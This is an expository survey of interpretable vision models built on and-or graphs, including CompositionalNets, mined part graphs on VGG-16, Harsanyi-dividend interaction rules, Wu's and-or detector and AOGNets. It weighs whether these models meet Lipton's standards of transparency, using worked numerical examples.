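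The team used two definitions from *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) to say what makes this approach interpretable. An interpretation maps an abstract concept, such as a predicted class, into a domain that people can understand, such as images. An explanation is the set of features in that domain that contributed to a particular decision. For a CompositionalNet, these features are the part detections and occluder locations marked on the image.

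An ordinary CNN with a heat map would also meet these definitions, so meeting them gives no reason to prefer a CompositionalNet. Montavon and colleagues wrote the definitions for post-hoc methods, which they contrast with building interpretability into a model. They wanted to describe a network's behaviour from the outside, without its inner workings, and their own example of an explanation is a heat map. The better reason to prefer a CompositionalNet is that the numbers it displays are the ones it adds up to reach its answer. However, marking a feature vector's contribution on a patch of the image assumes that the vector depends mainly on that patch.

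The original model also does not distinguish an object from its surroundings. Aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, so the weights for "aeroplane" include sky. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Object Detection under Occlusion with Context-Aware CompositionalNets*, found that this causes false alarms when the program searches a whole scene. To find a heavily covered car, it has to accept low scores, and then a patch of empty sky can pass as an aeroplane. They used the boxes around objects in the training images to learn separate weights for object and context, and combined the two as

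ω · context + (1 − ω) · object.

Setting ω to 0.5 gives the original model, and lowering it to 0.2 removed false responses of this kind in the paper's examples. Because the model's structure is explicit, the team could identify the cause of an error and reduce it by adjusting one number. In ordinary classification the change made little difference, because cropping had already removed most of the background.

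Kaushik, Kortylewski and Yuille (2024) report in *A Bayesian Approach to OOD Robustness in Image Classification* that CompositionalNets "degrade badly" when textures, weather or other conditions differ from those in training. They reasoned that such changes affect how parts look more than where they are. Unlike a fully connected layer, a CompositionalNet stores these separately, with the appearance of parts in its dictionary and their arrangement in its weights. This let them adapt the dictionary to unlabelled images from the new conditions and then learn the arrangement from the old labelled ones.

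Size is a harder problem for a human reader. On a 14 by 14 grid, with four poses and the 600 concepts of the 2019 version, a single class has 470,400 weights. Kortylewski, a member of the group, is also a senior author of *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025), which criticizes a classifier called NOVUM for its size. NOVUM represents each class as a three-dimensional box covered in feature vectors and, like a CompositionalNet, reaches its answer by adding up matches between image features and stored ones. The paper calls NOVUM "inherently opaque" because tens of thousands of stored vectors take part in the matching. Pham and colleagues therefore clustered the vectors of each class into a small set of concepts and classified with those. By that standard, a CompositionalNet needs more than a readable formula. A person can follow the arithmetic at one position, but a summary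 of the whole decision has to leave most of it out.

### Why only two layers

Kortylewski and colleagues describe their model as a simple two-layer and-or graph. Each pose is an AND node that combines the parts expected in that view, and each class is an OR node that chooses among its poses. The bicycle graph, with its side and front views, has the same structure. The choice between object and occluder at each position would also be an OR node by Zhu and Mumford's definition, but Kortylewski and colleagues do not include it.

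A CompositionalNet has a list of positions, each with its own weights, rather than a node for "wheel" like the one in the bicycle graph. A wheel can shift only as far as the weights at neighbouring positions allow, so the object must be centred and at roughly the expected size. The team cropped the images around the object for classification, while for detection the program tries the whole model at every position in the feature map.

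The team accepts that their model could be extended with more layers to represent wheels, wheel pairs and undercarriages as units. They stopped at two layers because two were enough for high accuracy on the standard datasets they tried, and because deeper graphs, in their view, had often required a great deal of supervision or produced structures that people could not interpret. For an and-or graph from 2015, for example, Wu and co-authors labelled 17 parts by hand on computer-generated images, whereas a CompositionalNet needs only the class of each training image. Other methods found the structure automatically, without such labelling, but the team considers two of them hard to interpret: a 2008 method that repeatedly clustered small components into larger ones, and Song and colleagues' detector, which cut objects into rectangles.

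The first reason concerns accuracy and is irrelevant to whether a deeper graph would explain more. The second is stronger, but most of the older systems used hand-designed features such as edge histograms, so their parts may have been hard to interpret because the features were weak. The team did not test a deeper graph on CNN features.

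## The case for growing an and-or graph on a trained network

Song-Chun Zhu's group had already put a deeper graph on CNN features. In *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets via Multi-Shot Learning*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a four-layer and-or graph on top of a trained VGG-16. They believed that a CNN trained to recognise whole animals also learns what heads and legs look like, without labels for those parts. This knowledge is spread over a very large number of units, and the graph indexes it. A person labels a few heads, and a program finds which parts of the network respond to them.

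The team had in mind tasks such as teaching a robot to pick up a cup by its handle, where nobody has time to label hundreds of handles first. They did not try to do without labels altogether. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering*, explain that no program could reliably tell meaningful parts from other ways of dividing up an object. An abdomen, for example, may have no outline of its own. ("AOG" stands for and-or graph.)

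### The four layers

Each graph describes one part of one category, such as a sheep's head:

| Layer | Node | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Semantic part | OR | The head |
| 2 | Part template | AND | A black head from the front, or a white head from the side |
| 3 | Latent pattern | OR | A corner of the nose, or the neck next to the head |
| 4 | CNN unit | Terminal | One number at one position in one channel |

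A person defines the top two layers by naming the part and its templates. The program finds the latent patterns, which have no names. Someone may describe a pattern as "a corner of the nose" after looking at where it responds.

A latent pattern belongs to a square window in a single channel, covering about 75 by 75 pixels of the image. Its alternatives are the units in that window, so the OR node allows the nose to be slightly higher or further left than usual. The patterns can come from any of the last nine of VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers, so one template can combine small details with larger shapes.

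The window partly avoids the problem of mixed channels, which led Yuille's group to use clusters instead. A channel that responds to both heads and tails can still help find a head if the program reads it only where part of the head should be.

### Parsing a sheep's head

The program works from the bottom up. A unit's score is its response minus penalties for being in an unusual place. The other layers follow three rules:

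- S(pattern) = max over units of S(unit)
- S(template) = max over positions of Σ [S(pattern) − position penalty]
- S(part) = max over templates of S(template)

Suppose a white sheep is standing side-on. In the window for the corner of the nose, one unit has a response worth 4.0 but loses 1.5 for its distance from the centre of the window. Another has a response worth 3.0 and loses 0.2. The pattern selects the second unit and scores 2.8. Each pattern also implies a position for the centre of the head, because the program knows how far the nose, ear or neck usually is from it. In this made-up example, the position penalty is a hundredth of the squared distance in pixels, up to a maximum of 1:

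| Latent pattern | Score | Implied centre of the head | Penalty if the centre is at 102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner of the nose | 2.8 | 100 | 0.04 |
| Ear | 2.0 | 104 | 0.04 |
| Neck | 1.2 | 140 | 1.00 |
| Total | 6.0 | | 1.08 |

The best centre is 102, which gives the side-view template a score of 4.92. If the front-view template scores 3.1, the program reports a head seen from the side, centred at 102. Without the maximum penalty, the best centre would be the average of the three, about 115, so one misplaced pattern would have moved the centre 13 pixels. In the actual graph, the penalty stops growing at 37 pixels. For each template, the reported box is always the average size of that template's labelled boxes.

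The graph also scores missing evidence differently from compositional voting, where an absent concept does not lower the score. In the graph, a unit that does not respond gets a fixed negative score, so a hidden nose lowers the head's score, but only by a limited amount.

The parse tree records which template was selected and which unit represented each pattern. It explains why the program placed the head where it did, but not why the network classified the animal as a sheep, because the network doesn't use the graph to classify. The team even cropped each photograph to the animal before looking for the head.

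### How the program finds latent patterns

The program starts by listing candidates, one for each combination of a channel and a window position. It then gives every candidate a score with two parts:

score = average over labelled images of [S(pattern) − position penalty] + 5 × average over all images of [response − displacement − 0.4 × squared distance to the part].

The first part of the score favours patterns that respond strongly and predict the labelled position. The second uses every image of the category, labelled or not, and favours patterns that appear often, stay close to their usual place and lie near the object part. The program keeps the highest-scoring candidates from each layer. If several windows in a channel nearly coincide, it keeps only the best one.

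A handful of labels can be enough because the unlabelled images show which patterns recur. A channel might respond to a scratch on the one tiger whose head somebody labelled, but it would not respond in the same place on other tigers. The method also has little to learn about each pattern, only its channel and the centre of its window. The labelled boxes then give the usual distance from the pattern to the part. With three labelled examples per part, the graphs located heads and legs more accurately than the detectors the team compared them with. A pattern that appears often may still not belong to the animal. Grass that usually surrounds a grazing sheep's head could also score well, and the method deliberately accepts patterns from the surroundings.

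Building a graph does not change the CNN's weights, so someone can add a graph for an animal's legs later without affecting the one for its head. Retraining the network for legs, by contrast, could shift the features that the head graph relies on. This advantage holds only within a category, because the team first fine-tuned VGG-16 to distinguish each kind of animal from background images and then froze it.

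### Separating the parts mixed in one filter

A horse's head and neck can both activate the same filter, producing two peaks in its channel. In *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) separated such peaks without using part labels or training new filters to represent one part each. They assumed that a peak caused by a real part keeps a steady distance from the peaks that other filters produce for neighbouring parts, whereas a peak caused by background texture need not.

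Their explanatory graph has one layer for each of several convolutional layers. Each node stands for one part pattern in one filter, and has links to 15 nodes in the layer above. The program learns the top layer first and uses it to predict positions in the next one down:

expected position = usual position + (upper node's position in this image − upper node's usual position).

For example, if a node is usually at 80 and the linked node above it has moved from 100 to 120, the program predicts that the lower node will be at 100. With 15 links, it combines 15 such predictions.

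The nodes of one filter form a mixture like the one behind the visual concepts, but over positions in the image instead of directions of feature vectors. Each node is a bell curve around its expected position, and an extra component accounts for activity that no node explains. The program fits this mixture much as Deng and colleagues fitted theirs, but it also chooses the links between nodes. For VGG-16, the team gave each filter 20 nodes in the graph's two upper layers and 40 in its two lower layers. They chose these numbers in advance, so the graph cannot be used to count the parts a filter mixes. They also say that the graph keeps only the network's major part patterns.

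Zhang and colleagues tested whether each node follows one part by measuring how much its distance from the head, back and tail of birds varied between photographs. They called this variation "location instability". For VGG-16, it averaged 0.064 of the image's diagonal for the nodes and 0.140 for whole filters. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with a different design, the figures were 0.085 and 0.133. The program was not given the positions of these body parts during learning, which makes the result more convincing. But it had selected patterns for their stable spacing, so this test favours them. A node could also do well by following a point that isn't a recognizable part, such as one just behind the beak.

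The nodes can then replace the latent patterns in the four-layer graph. The program takes one labelled head, finds the nodes that respond strongly near it, and uses them as the template's children.

### Asking about badly explained objects

In the 2017 tests, raising the number of labels from 3 to 12 with the same three templates improved the predicted part centres by less than three percentage points. The team concluded that labelling new templates would help more than adding labels to existing ones. The question-answering version of the method therefore looks for images that the graph explains badly and asks a person about them.

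The program first uses the current graph to find the part in every unlabelled image. It then estimates how much it would gain by asking about each one. It assumes that a label would raise the image's score to the average for labelled images, and that similar images would improve too:

expected rise in a similar image = (average labelled score − score of the image in question) × e^(−4d),

where d is the cosine distance between the two images' features in the top convolutional layer. Suppose an image scores 8 below the average. An image at a distance of 0.1 would gain about 5.4, and one at a distance of 0.5 would gain only 1.1. The program picks the question with the greatest expected benefit over the whole collection. A badly explained image that resembles many others therefore ranks above an oddity that resembles none.

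The person can give one of five answers:

1. The result is correct.
2. The template is right, but the position is wrong.
3. Both are wrong.
4. The part needs a new template.
5. The part is not in the image.

After answers 2, 3 and 4, the person also draws a box around the part. The program uses the box to refine an existing branch or, after answer 4, to grow a new one. The graphs had about 3 templates per part after 5 labels and about 16 after 30. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC animals, the graphs performed better with 11 labels than a standard detector did with 60.

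An explicit graph lets a person correct a template without changing the rest of the model. However, the program uses the graph's own scores to find the graph's mistakes. If the graph places a head on the tail with a high score, the program is unlikely to ask a person about that image.

### And-or rules for a network's output

Zhang's group, now at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, later studied why a network gives its final output, which the 2017 graph could not explain. They hid pieces of the input, recorded how the output changed, and described the changes with and-or rules, rather than looking for parts inside the network. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method for deep neural networks (DNNs) in general, including CNNs.

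Divide an input into n pieces, such as image patches. Each piece can be visible or masked, meaning that a neutral baseline value replaces it, so there are 2ⁿ versions of the input. Let v(T) be the network's output when only the pieces in the set T are visible. For a classifier, this is usually the log odds of the correct class, log[p / (1 − p)]. The effect of a set of pieces S is

w(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T),

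where the sum runs over all subsets T of S, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. Game theorists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. It measures what a group of players achieves together beyond the contributions of all its smaller groups.

Suppose a network's output for "bicycle" is 0 with everything masked, 1.0 with only a wheel visible, 0.5 with only the frame visible and 4.0 with both. The joint effect of the wheel and the frame is 4.0 − 1.0 − 0.5 + 0 = 2.5. This is an AND rule, because masking either part removes all 2.5.

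Ren and colleagues proved that, for each of the 2ⁿ maskings, the effects of all the fully visible sets add up to the network's output. In the example, 1.0 + 0.5 + 2.5 = 4.0. They also found that most effects were close to zero and that 10 to 100 effects were usually enough to approximate the output. They drew these as an and-or graph, with the pieces at the bottom and an AND node for each important set. When several sets contain the same pieces, the program can give those pieces a shared node to shorten the description. Ren and colleagues call the top node an OR node, but it adds up all the active effects, whereas Zhu and Mumford's OR nodes choose between alternatives.

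Later versions add OR effects, which apply when at least one piece in a set is visible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of recognising the sky from any one of several blue patches. With ten patches, a single OR effect of 1 can express this rule. Using only AND effects would take 1,023 of them, with +1 for each patch, −1 for each pair, +1 for each group of three, and so on.

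*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), a study of language models, shows that an OR effect is mathematically an AND effect with the masked and visible states swapped. The program must still set how much of the output each type explains. According to *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (2026), it starts with an equal split for every masking, then adjusts the shares to minimize the total size of all the effects.

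### Whether the match means anything

The exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because algebra guarantees it for any network, even one with random weights. The method converts 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ effects, and the conversion is reversible. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026), which deals with cooperative games, proves the same formula without assuming anything about how the function v behaves. When the effects within S are added up, each v(B) for a smaller set B appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so these terms cancel and only v(S) remains. On this measure, Ren and colleagues reported errors above 30 for every rival method and a few billionths or less for their own, which is only the rounding error in an identity.

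Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, acknowledge that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation". They reply that the formula guarantees the total, but not that the effects will be few or that the same ones will recur. In their experiments, each input had about 20 to 80 large effects. A list of 30 to 100 sets covered more than 60% to 80% of the large effects found across a category. When two networks were trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of the large effects in one were also large in the other, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen sets. A given set usually pushed the output in the same direction.

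Li and Zhang also trained networks on data with random labels or added noise. The effects still added up to the output, as the formula guarantees, but fewer of them recurred. This is the best evidence that recurrence measures something the formula does not guarantee. As a different check, Ren and colleagues trained two small networks to compute known and-or formulas. The largest effects overlapped with the correct terms by 97% and 98%. This shows that the method can recover and-or rules from a network that has learned them, but not that an ordinary image classifier uses such rules.

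The evidence that a few effects are enough has since grown. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, tested image, language and 3D-shape models. Inputs had an average of 10.2 to 79.1 large effects, depending on the model, and the 100 largest effects explained 99.7% of the variation in the output across all maskings.

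For photographs, though, "all maskings" covers only ten of the 25 blocks into which the team divided an early feature map. These ten had the highest average activation, and the other 15 always stayed visible. Ten blocks give 1,024 maskings, so the 100 effects summarise about ten times as many outputs. Masking all 25 blocks in every combination would take more than 33 million runs of the network per image. The program also searches for the smallest effects that reproduce the outputs within a set tolerance, so part of the simplicity comes from the search. The baseline values also matter, and in 2021 Ren and colleagues adjusted them to reduce the number of large effects.

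The 2023 proof by Ren and colleagues gives conditions under which the effects must be few. Very large sets must have no effect, the average output must rise as more pieces become visible, and it must not fall sharply when some are hidden. Positive and negative effects must also not almost cancel out. In tests on three language models, 84.5% to 89.9% of inputs met the condition that the average output rises. The proof applies widely because it does not depend on the network's architecture, but this generality also weakens the case for treating the few effects as concepts. Any function that meets the conditions will have few large effects, even if it contains nothing like the concept of a wheel.

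Recurrence is therefore the stronger argument, but the results are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 100 sets covered 83.0% of the large effects for faces with glasses and 68.7% for 3D models of motorbikes. In both cases, people had already divided the inputs into named parts, such as eyes or wheels. A block in a fixed grid may contain an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, so the same set of blocks may represent different things in different photographs.

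In another test, they trained two copies of VGG-16 on separate halves of an image collection. Measured by size, the copies shared only 42.7% of the positive effects and 31.6% of the negative ones. The share was above 70% for single pieces but about 33% for sets of six. The effect of a single piece is just that patch's importance score and needs no AND node, so the more complex rules recurred least.

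Zhang and colleagues accept that their model is "not fully equivalent to the true function" of the network. They describe it as a projection of the network's reasoning onto and-or rules, and say the network may also use other kinds of patterns.

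## The case for building the grammar into the network

Zhang and colleagues keep their and-or rules separate from the network, so they have to check how well the two match. Tianfu Wu's group avoids this problem by making the and-or graph one of the network's layers. The network then uses the graph in every decision, and one training procedure adjusts both the graph's scores and the filters beneath it.

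The group applied the idea in two networks. One is an object detector that uses a graph to divide an image region into parts and selects one division for each object. The other, AOGNets, uses a grammar to lay out the connections of the backbone itself and does not select a division.

### Cutting a box into rectangles

The detector is a modified R-CNN (region-based convolutional network). One part of an R-CNN proposes boxes that might contain an object, and another part decides what each box contains and adjusts the box's edges. The second part usually lays a fixed grid over the box, such as 7 by 7 cells, and combines the cells in the same way every time. Wu and colleagues kept the grid but combined its cells with the and-or graph of rectangles that Song and colleagues designed in 2013.

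The grammar offers three options for any rectangle of cells:

- Stop, and treat the rectangle as a single part. This is a terminal node.
- Cut it vertically into a left and a right rectangle. This is an AND node.
- Cut it horizontally into an upper and a lower rectangle. This is also an AND node.

An OR node for each rectangle chooses among these options, including the different places where a cut could fall. The program applies the rules again to each piece until it reaches single cells. Two-way cuts are enough to produce layouts with more than two parts. *Online Object Tracking, Learning and Parsing with And-Or Graphs* (2015), which uses the same graph to follow objects in video, shows that cutting a box twice can give the same three parts as dividing it in one step.

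The network computes a separate score map for each terminal node and category by applying 1 by 1 filters to the backbone's last feature map. A terminal's score for "bicycle" is the average of its bicycle map inside its rectangle. The lower left corner of a bicycle therefore has a different filter from the lower right corner. With 20 object categories and one for background, even a 3 by 3 grid needs more than 700 maps. A 7 by 7 grid with rectangles as small as one cell was too slow to train in 2017, so the team required every rectangle on that grid to be at least two cells wide and high.

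A 2 by 2 grid is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that the box contains a bicycle seen from the side, and that the four cells score 0.3 and 0.2 in the top row and 1.2 and 1.1 in the bottom row. With made-up scores for the larger rectangles, the OR nodes choose as follows:

| Rectangle | Uncut | Cut | OR node keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.0 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.0, uncut |
| Bottom row | 0.8 | 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 | 2.3, cut |
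| Left column | 0.9 | 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5 | 1.5, cut |
| Right column | 0.8 | 0.2 + 1.1 = 1.3 | 1.3, cut |
| Whole box | 1.5 | rows: 1.0 + 2.3 = 3.3; columns: 1.5 + 1.3 = 2.8 | 3.3, rows |

The best parse tree has one wide rectangle above two small ones. A reader might see the wide one as the handlebars and saddle and the small ones as wheels, but the grammar identifies them only by their positions in the box. Wu and colleagues offer this tree as the rationale for the detection.

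The program then divides the total by the number of terminals in the tree, because a tree with more terminals has more scores to add up. The final score is 3.3 / 3 = 1.1. But the program makes this correction only after the OR nodes have chosen, so the OR node chose the larger sum even though the uncut box scored 1.5, higher than 1.1. When scores are positive, choosing by sum favours finer cuts, whether or not they follow the object's parts.

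The program takes the maximum separately for each category, so every box has 21 best trees. A user could compare the tree for "bicycle" with the one for "motorbike" to see where the evidence differed. Since both halves of every cut stay in the tree, its rectangles normally cover the whole box. For boxes that fit an object badly, Wu and colleagues added an OR node at the top. This node can start from any rectangle covering more than half of the grid, and so leave out a strip of background. The tree explains only the category, because a separate branch of the network adjusts the edges of the box.

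### Averaging before choosing

Taking a maximum causes a problem at the start of training. Only the winning alternative affects the output, so the output provides no information about how to improve the others. The filters behind the terminal scores start with random values, so the first winners are random too. A rectangle whose filter could have learned to detect wheels might never be chosen and so never improve.

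Wu and colleagues therefore begin with a stage called folding, in which each OR node averages the scores of its alternatives. In the example, the bottom row would score (0.8 + 2.3) / 2 = 1.55, with both the uncut row and its two cells contributing. This way, every terminal filter gets some training. After one or two passes through the training images, the next stage, called unfolding, begins, and the OR nodes take the maximum instead. By then the scores carry some information, so the choices are no longer arbitrary.

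The team also tested detectors that stayed in the folding stage throughout, averaging at the OR nodes instead of choosing one branch, and these detectors were about as accurate. The choice seems to matter mainly for the explanation, because averaging does not give a single division of the box that explains why the detector found a bicycle.

*Towards Interpretable Object Detection by Unfolding Latent Structures* (Wu and Song, 2019) revised the group's detector. Folding takes up about half of the training. Each terminal now produces a short list of features, typically 20 numbers, instead of a score for each category. A small network of two fully connected layers takes the features of all the terminals and gives each terminal a value between 0 and 1. AND nodes average the values of their children, and OR nodes choose the child with the highest value. Averaging removes the advantage that finer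 cuts had when scores were added.

But the new tree explains less. The values do not depend on the category, so there is only one tree per box, and a user can no longer compare the tree for a bicycle with the tree for a motorbike. The network keeps the features of the terminals in the tree and sets the rest to zero. A fully connected layer can then combine the features to decide the category and adjust the box. The tree shows which rectangles supplied the features, but not how much each one counted towards "bicycle". The values that determined the tree also come from a small opaque network.

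### Recovering structure that nobody taught

The 2017 paper also proposes a general way to think about interpretability. Wu and colleagues order visual tasks by detail, from naming what an image contains, through locating objects and finding their parts, to accounting for every pixel. In their view, a model is more interpretable the better it can recover structure more detailed than its training labels. For example, an image classifier trained only on category names is more interpretable if it can also locate the object, and a person detector trained only on boxes is more interpretable if it can also work out the person's pose.

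One advantage of this proposal is that it suggests a test. Researchers could train a detector without part labels, then compare its parse trees with labels that they had held back. Wu and colleagues did not do this. They published examples of parse trees and listed the difficulty of measuring interpretability as one of the method's two main limitations. (The other was that the graph did not improve accuracy.)

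The proposal, like the definitions that Kortylewski and colleagues used, does not rule out an ordinary CNN with a heat map, which can often locate an object after learning only category names. The proposal measures what information someone can recover from a model, not whether the model relies on that information.

By 2019, Wu and Song had acknowledged that it was "not easy to interpret the 'meaningfulness'" of the graph their detector had learned. They worried that the network would settle on a few rectangles that separate the categories well but mean nothing to a person. One countermeasure they tried was removing the highest-valued terminals during parsing, to force the network to explore other divisions. They used this version for most of their published examples.

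They also suggested adding two terms to the training loss in future work. One would reward a detector for concentrating on a single meaningful division of each object and keeping it when the image changes slightly. The other would reward it for using only a few divisions within a category, so that most bicycles, for example, would have one of a small number of trees. Both would make the trees easier to learn and compare. Neither guarantees meaningful parts, though, because a detector that never divided the box would be perfectly consistent but reveal nothing about parts.

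### A grammar for the network's own wiring

In AOGNets, Li and colleagues apply the grammar to the channels of a feature map instead of to regions of the image. They divide the channels into N equal groups and treat the groups as a sentence of N words. With 512 channels and N = 4, each word is a stack of 128 channels that covers the whole image.

The rules resemble those of the detector, but a sentence has only one dimension, so there is only one direction in which to cut it. Any run of neighbouring words can stay whole or split into a left and a right part. Call the four words A, B, C and D. They form ten runs, each with one OR node and one terminal node. A run of k words can split in k − 1 places, and each split is an AND node:

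| Length | Runs | OR nodes | Terminal nodes | AND nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | AB, BC, CD | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | ABC, BCD | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | ABCD | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The computer starts with the short runs and builds up to the long ones. For the run AB, the terminal node takes the 256 channels of A and B directly from the input. The AND node joins the 128-channel outputs for A and B end to end to make 256 channels. The OR node then adds the terminal node's output to the AND node's output, number by number, which is possible because every alternative for a run has the same number of channels. Each node also applies a short series of convolutions to its input before passing it on, so the node for AB can detect patterns that involve both words.

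Li and colleagues then prune the block. They start at the top and drop any split that mirrors one they have already kept. The run ABCD can split as A + BCD, AB + CD or ABC + D, and they drop the last because it mirrors the first. Likewise, they keep B + CD and drop BC + D. No remaining split uses the runs ABC and BC, so they remove those too. The pruned block has 8 runs, with 8 terminal nodes, 8 OR nodes and 5 AND nodes. Because it is smaller, they can use more channels for the same total number of weights.

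Li and colleagues link neighbouring nodes of the same type and length sideways, so that one node's output also feeds the next. They compare these links to a dependency grammar, in which words connect directly to other words. In the pruned block, CD reaches the top by two routes, through AB + CD and through B + CD. Each node passes on a copy of its input along with its newly computed features, so the top node would receive the copy from CD twice. To correct for this, Li and colleagues give each route half the weight.

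A full AOGNet stacks several blocks. The version with 40 million weights has eight blocks, five with four words each and three with two words each. On the ImageNet classification benchmark, it was more accurate than several standard networks of similar size.

The layout comes from the Cocke-Younger-Kasami (CYK) algorithm, a method from the 1960s for parsing sentences. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every run of neighbouring words. It fills in the short runs first, then uses the grammar's rules to find what each longer run could be. For example, under the rule S → DE, if one run can be a D and the next can be an E, the two together can be an S. The table for a four-word sentence has ten entries, which correspond to the ten runs in the unpruned block.

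AOGNets keep the table but have no rules like S → DE. Their nodes have no labels such as "noun phrase" or "wheel", and the grammar permits every split before pruning. The grammar describes how to wire a network, not what an image contains, so Li and colleagues call it a "network generator". *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars* (Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues, 2022) took this use of grammar further. Each sentence that its grammar can produce is a complete network design, and a program searches a space of about 10⁴⁴⁶ designs for accurate ones, without aiming for readability.

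### Choosing an alternative or adding them all

Once trained, the 2017 detector selects one alternative at each OR node for each image and category, whereas an AOGNet adds all the alternatives for every image. The full four-word block contains 15 possible parse trees and the pruned block contains 8, but the network computes them together without selecting one, so a user cannot get a parse tree from it.

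Li and colleagues explain that the addition serves to "integrate out" the different decompositions, which in probability theory means adding up the probabilities of all the ways something could have happened when it does not matter which one did. Song and colleagues had already used both operations in 2013. To measure how similar two photographs were, their program averaged over the alternatives at each OR node, because it did not yet need to choose a set of parts. When it later needed the parts, it selected the alternative with the lowest error rate at each OR node.

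There is a good argument for addition when the goal is only to name a category. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, studied sentences from artificial grammars in which the category sits at the top of the parse tree. If the rules and their probabilities are known, the most accurate method is to add up the probabilities of all the parse trees for each category, because the most probable single tree can belong to the wrong one. Suppose that, for an image, one tree under "bicycle" has a probability of 0.3, while two trees under "motorbike" have 0.2 each. If both categories are equally common, the sum favours "motorbike" by 0.4 to 0.3, but the best single tree gives "bicycle".

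This argument applies to AOGNets only by analogy, because their OR nodes add feature maps, not probabilities. Each sum then goes through more convolutions, which mix the alternatives further. Li and colleagues also defend adding on practical grounds, because it lets later layers reuse earlier features, much as in ResNet, a widely used type of CNN that adds a layer's input to its output. The AND nodes join features end to end, as in DenseNet, another successful design.

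Making the OR nodes choose would not be enough for an AOGNet to explain its output. A tree with the split A + BCD would show that the network had processed the first 128 channels separately from the other 384, but it would not identify any region of the image. A cut in the detector at least separates the top of a box from the bottom. Pruning mirrored splits also loses little in an AOGNet because the order of the channels is arbitrary, whereas the left and right sides of a car in a photograph are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues base their evidence of interpretability on network dissection, which tests whether individual units match labelled concepts, rather than on the grammar's trees.

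### How much structure to supply

Research on language offers a clearer test of whether building in a grammar helps. In *Neuro-symbolic Syntactic Parsing*, Zanzotto, Ranaldi and Satta (2026) argue that it makes little sense to have a network rediscover an algorithm people already know. They wrote the CYK parsing algorithm into a network as a series of matrix multiplications, with the grammar's rules stored in one of the matrices. On four variations of a very simple grammar, their network parsed better than language models with more than 20 billion weights that were given examples in the prompt. It also beat smaller language models they had fine-tuned for the task.

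But those researchers knew the correct grammar, and nobody has a comparable grammar for photographs. The rules in Wu's detector specify only that a rectangle can be cut in two, so the network must learn which cuts are useful during training. The grammar gives the network a place to record its parts but very little information about what those parts should be.

Parley and colleagues' results also weaken the claim that a network needs a built-in grammar to use this kind of structure. They trained ordinary CNNs and transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to name the category at the top of the tree from the sentence alone, with no parse trees in the training data. The networks needed as many examples as predicted for an algorithm that infers the rules one level at a time, which suggests that they had learned to parse. A built-in graph would still make the parse easier to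 inspect, because people would know where to find it. In an ordinary network, they would first have to work out how the parse is represented.

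## The case against calling these models interpretable

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers often call a model interpretable without saying what they mean. Lipton asked them to choose a specific definition and show that their model meets it, and distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent:

- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's weights and work through every step of the calculation in a reasonable time.
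- Decomposability: every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always reaches the same solution.

These are demanding standards. Lipton points out that a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by the three senses, and it limits the depth of decision trees so that a person can follow each one.

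The constructions described so far do unevenly:

| Model | Can a person work through a decision? | Do the components have intuitive meanings? | Do people understand the training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised classifier | No: 39,200 factors per category | Yes, if the visual concepts do | Yes for the probabilities, which are smoothed counts; no for the CNN |
| CompositionalNet | No: 470,400 weights per class | Yes, if the visual concepts do | No |
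| Mined part graph | No: about 4,600 leaves for one head | The head and its templates do; the latent patterns have no names | Yes for choosing the patterns, which is a ranking; no for the CNN |
| And-or detector of 2017 | Yes, starting from the terminal scores | The cuts and sums do; the rectangles need not match parts | No |
| AOGNet | No | Not by design | No |

Nearly all large neural networks fail the test in the last column, so it does little to distinguish these models from others. The sceptics' main objections concern the other two tests.

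### Readable sums, unreadable terms

The bicycle's parse tree did not show why the first wheel scored 2.0. It therefore does not meet Lipton's second sense, which requires each input to be understandable on its own and so rules out models with "anonymous features", such as a CNN's feature vectors.

An and-or graph is little evidence by itself that a model is interpretable. Anyone can turn an ordinary classifier into such a graph by treating its final category scores as terminal nodes and adding an OR node that picks the highest. This graph would be exact and tiny, but it would explain nothing, because all the recognition would happen below the terminals. A model's interpretability therefore depends on how much of the recognition happens in the graph.

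The 2017 detector leaves rather little of the recognition to its and-or graph. Wu and colleagues compute the terminal scores from the backbone's last feature map, where one feature vector can depend on most of the image, so the backbone may already have recognised the bicycle. A terminal in the lower left corner could score highly because of the handlebars, and the parse tree would look the same as if it had responded to a wheel. Deng and colleagues' classifier starts earlier, at VGG-16's fourth pooling layer, so it has more of the recognition left to do, but ten of the network's 13 convolutional layers still come before it.

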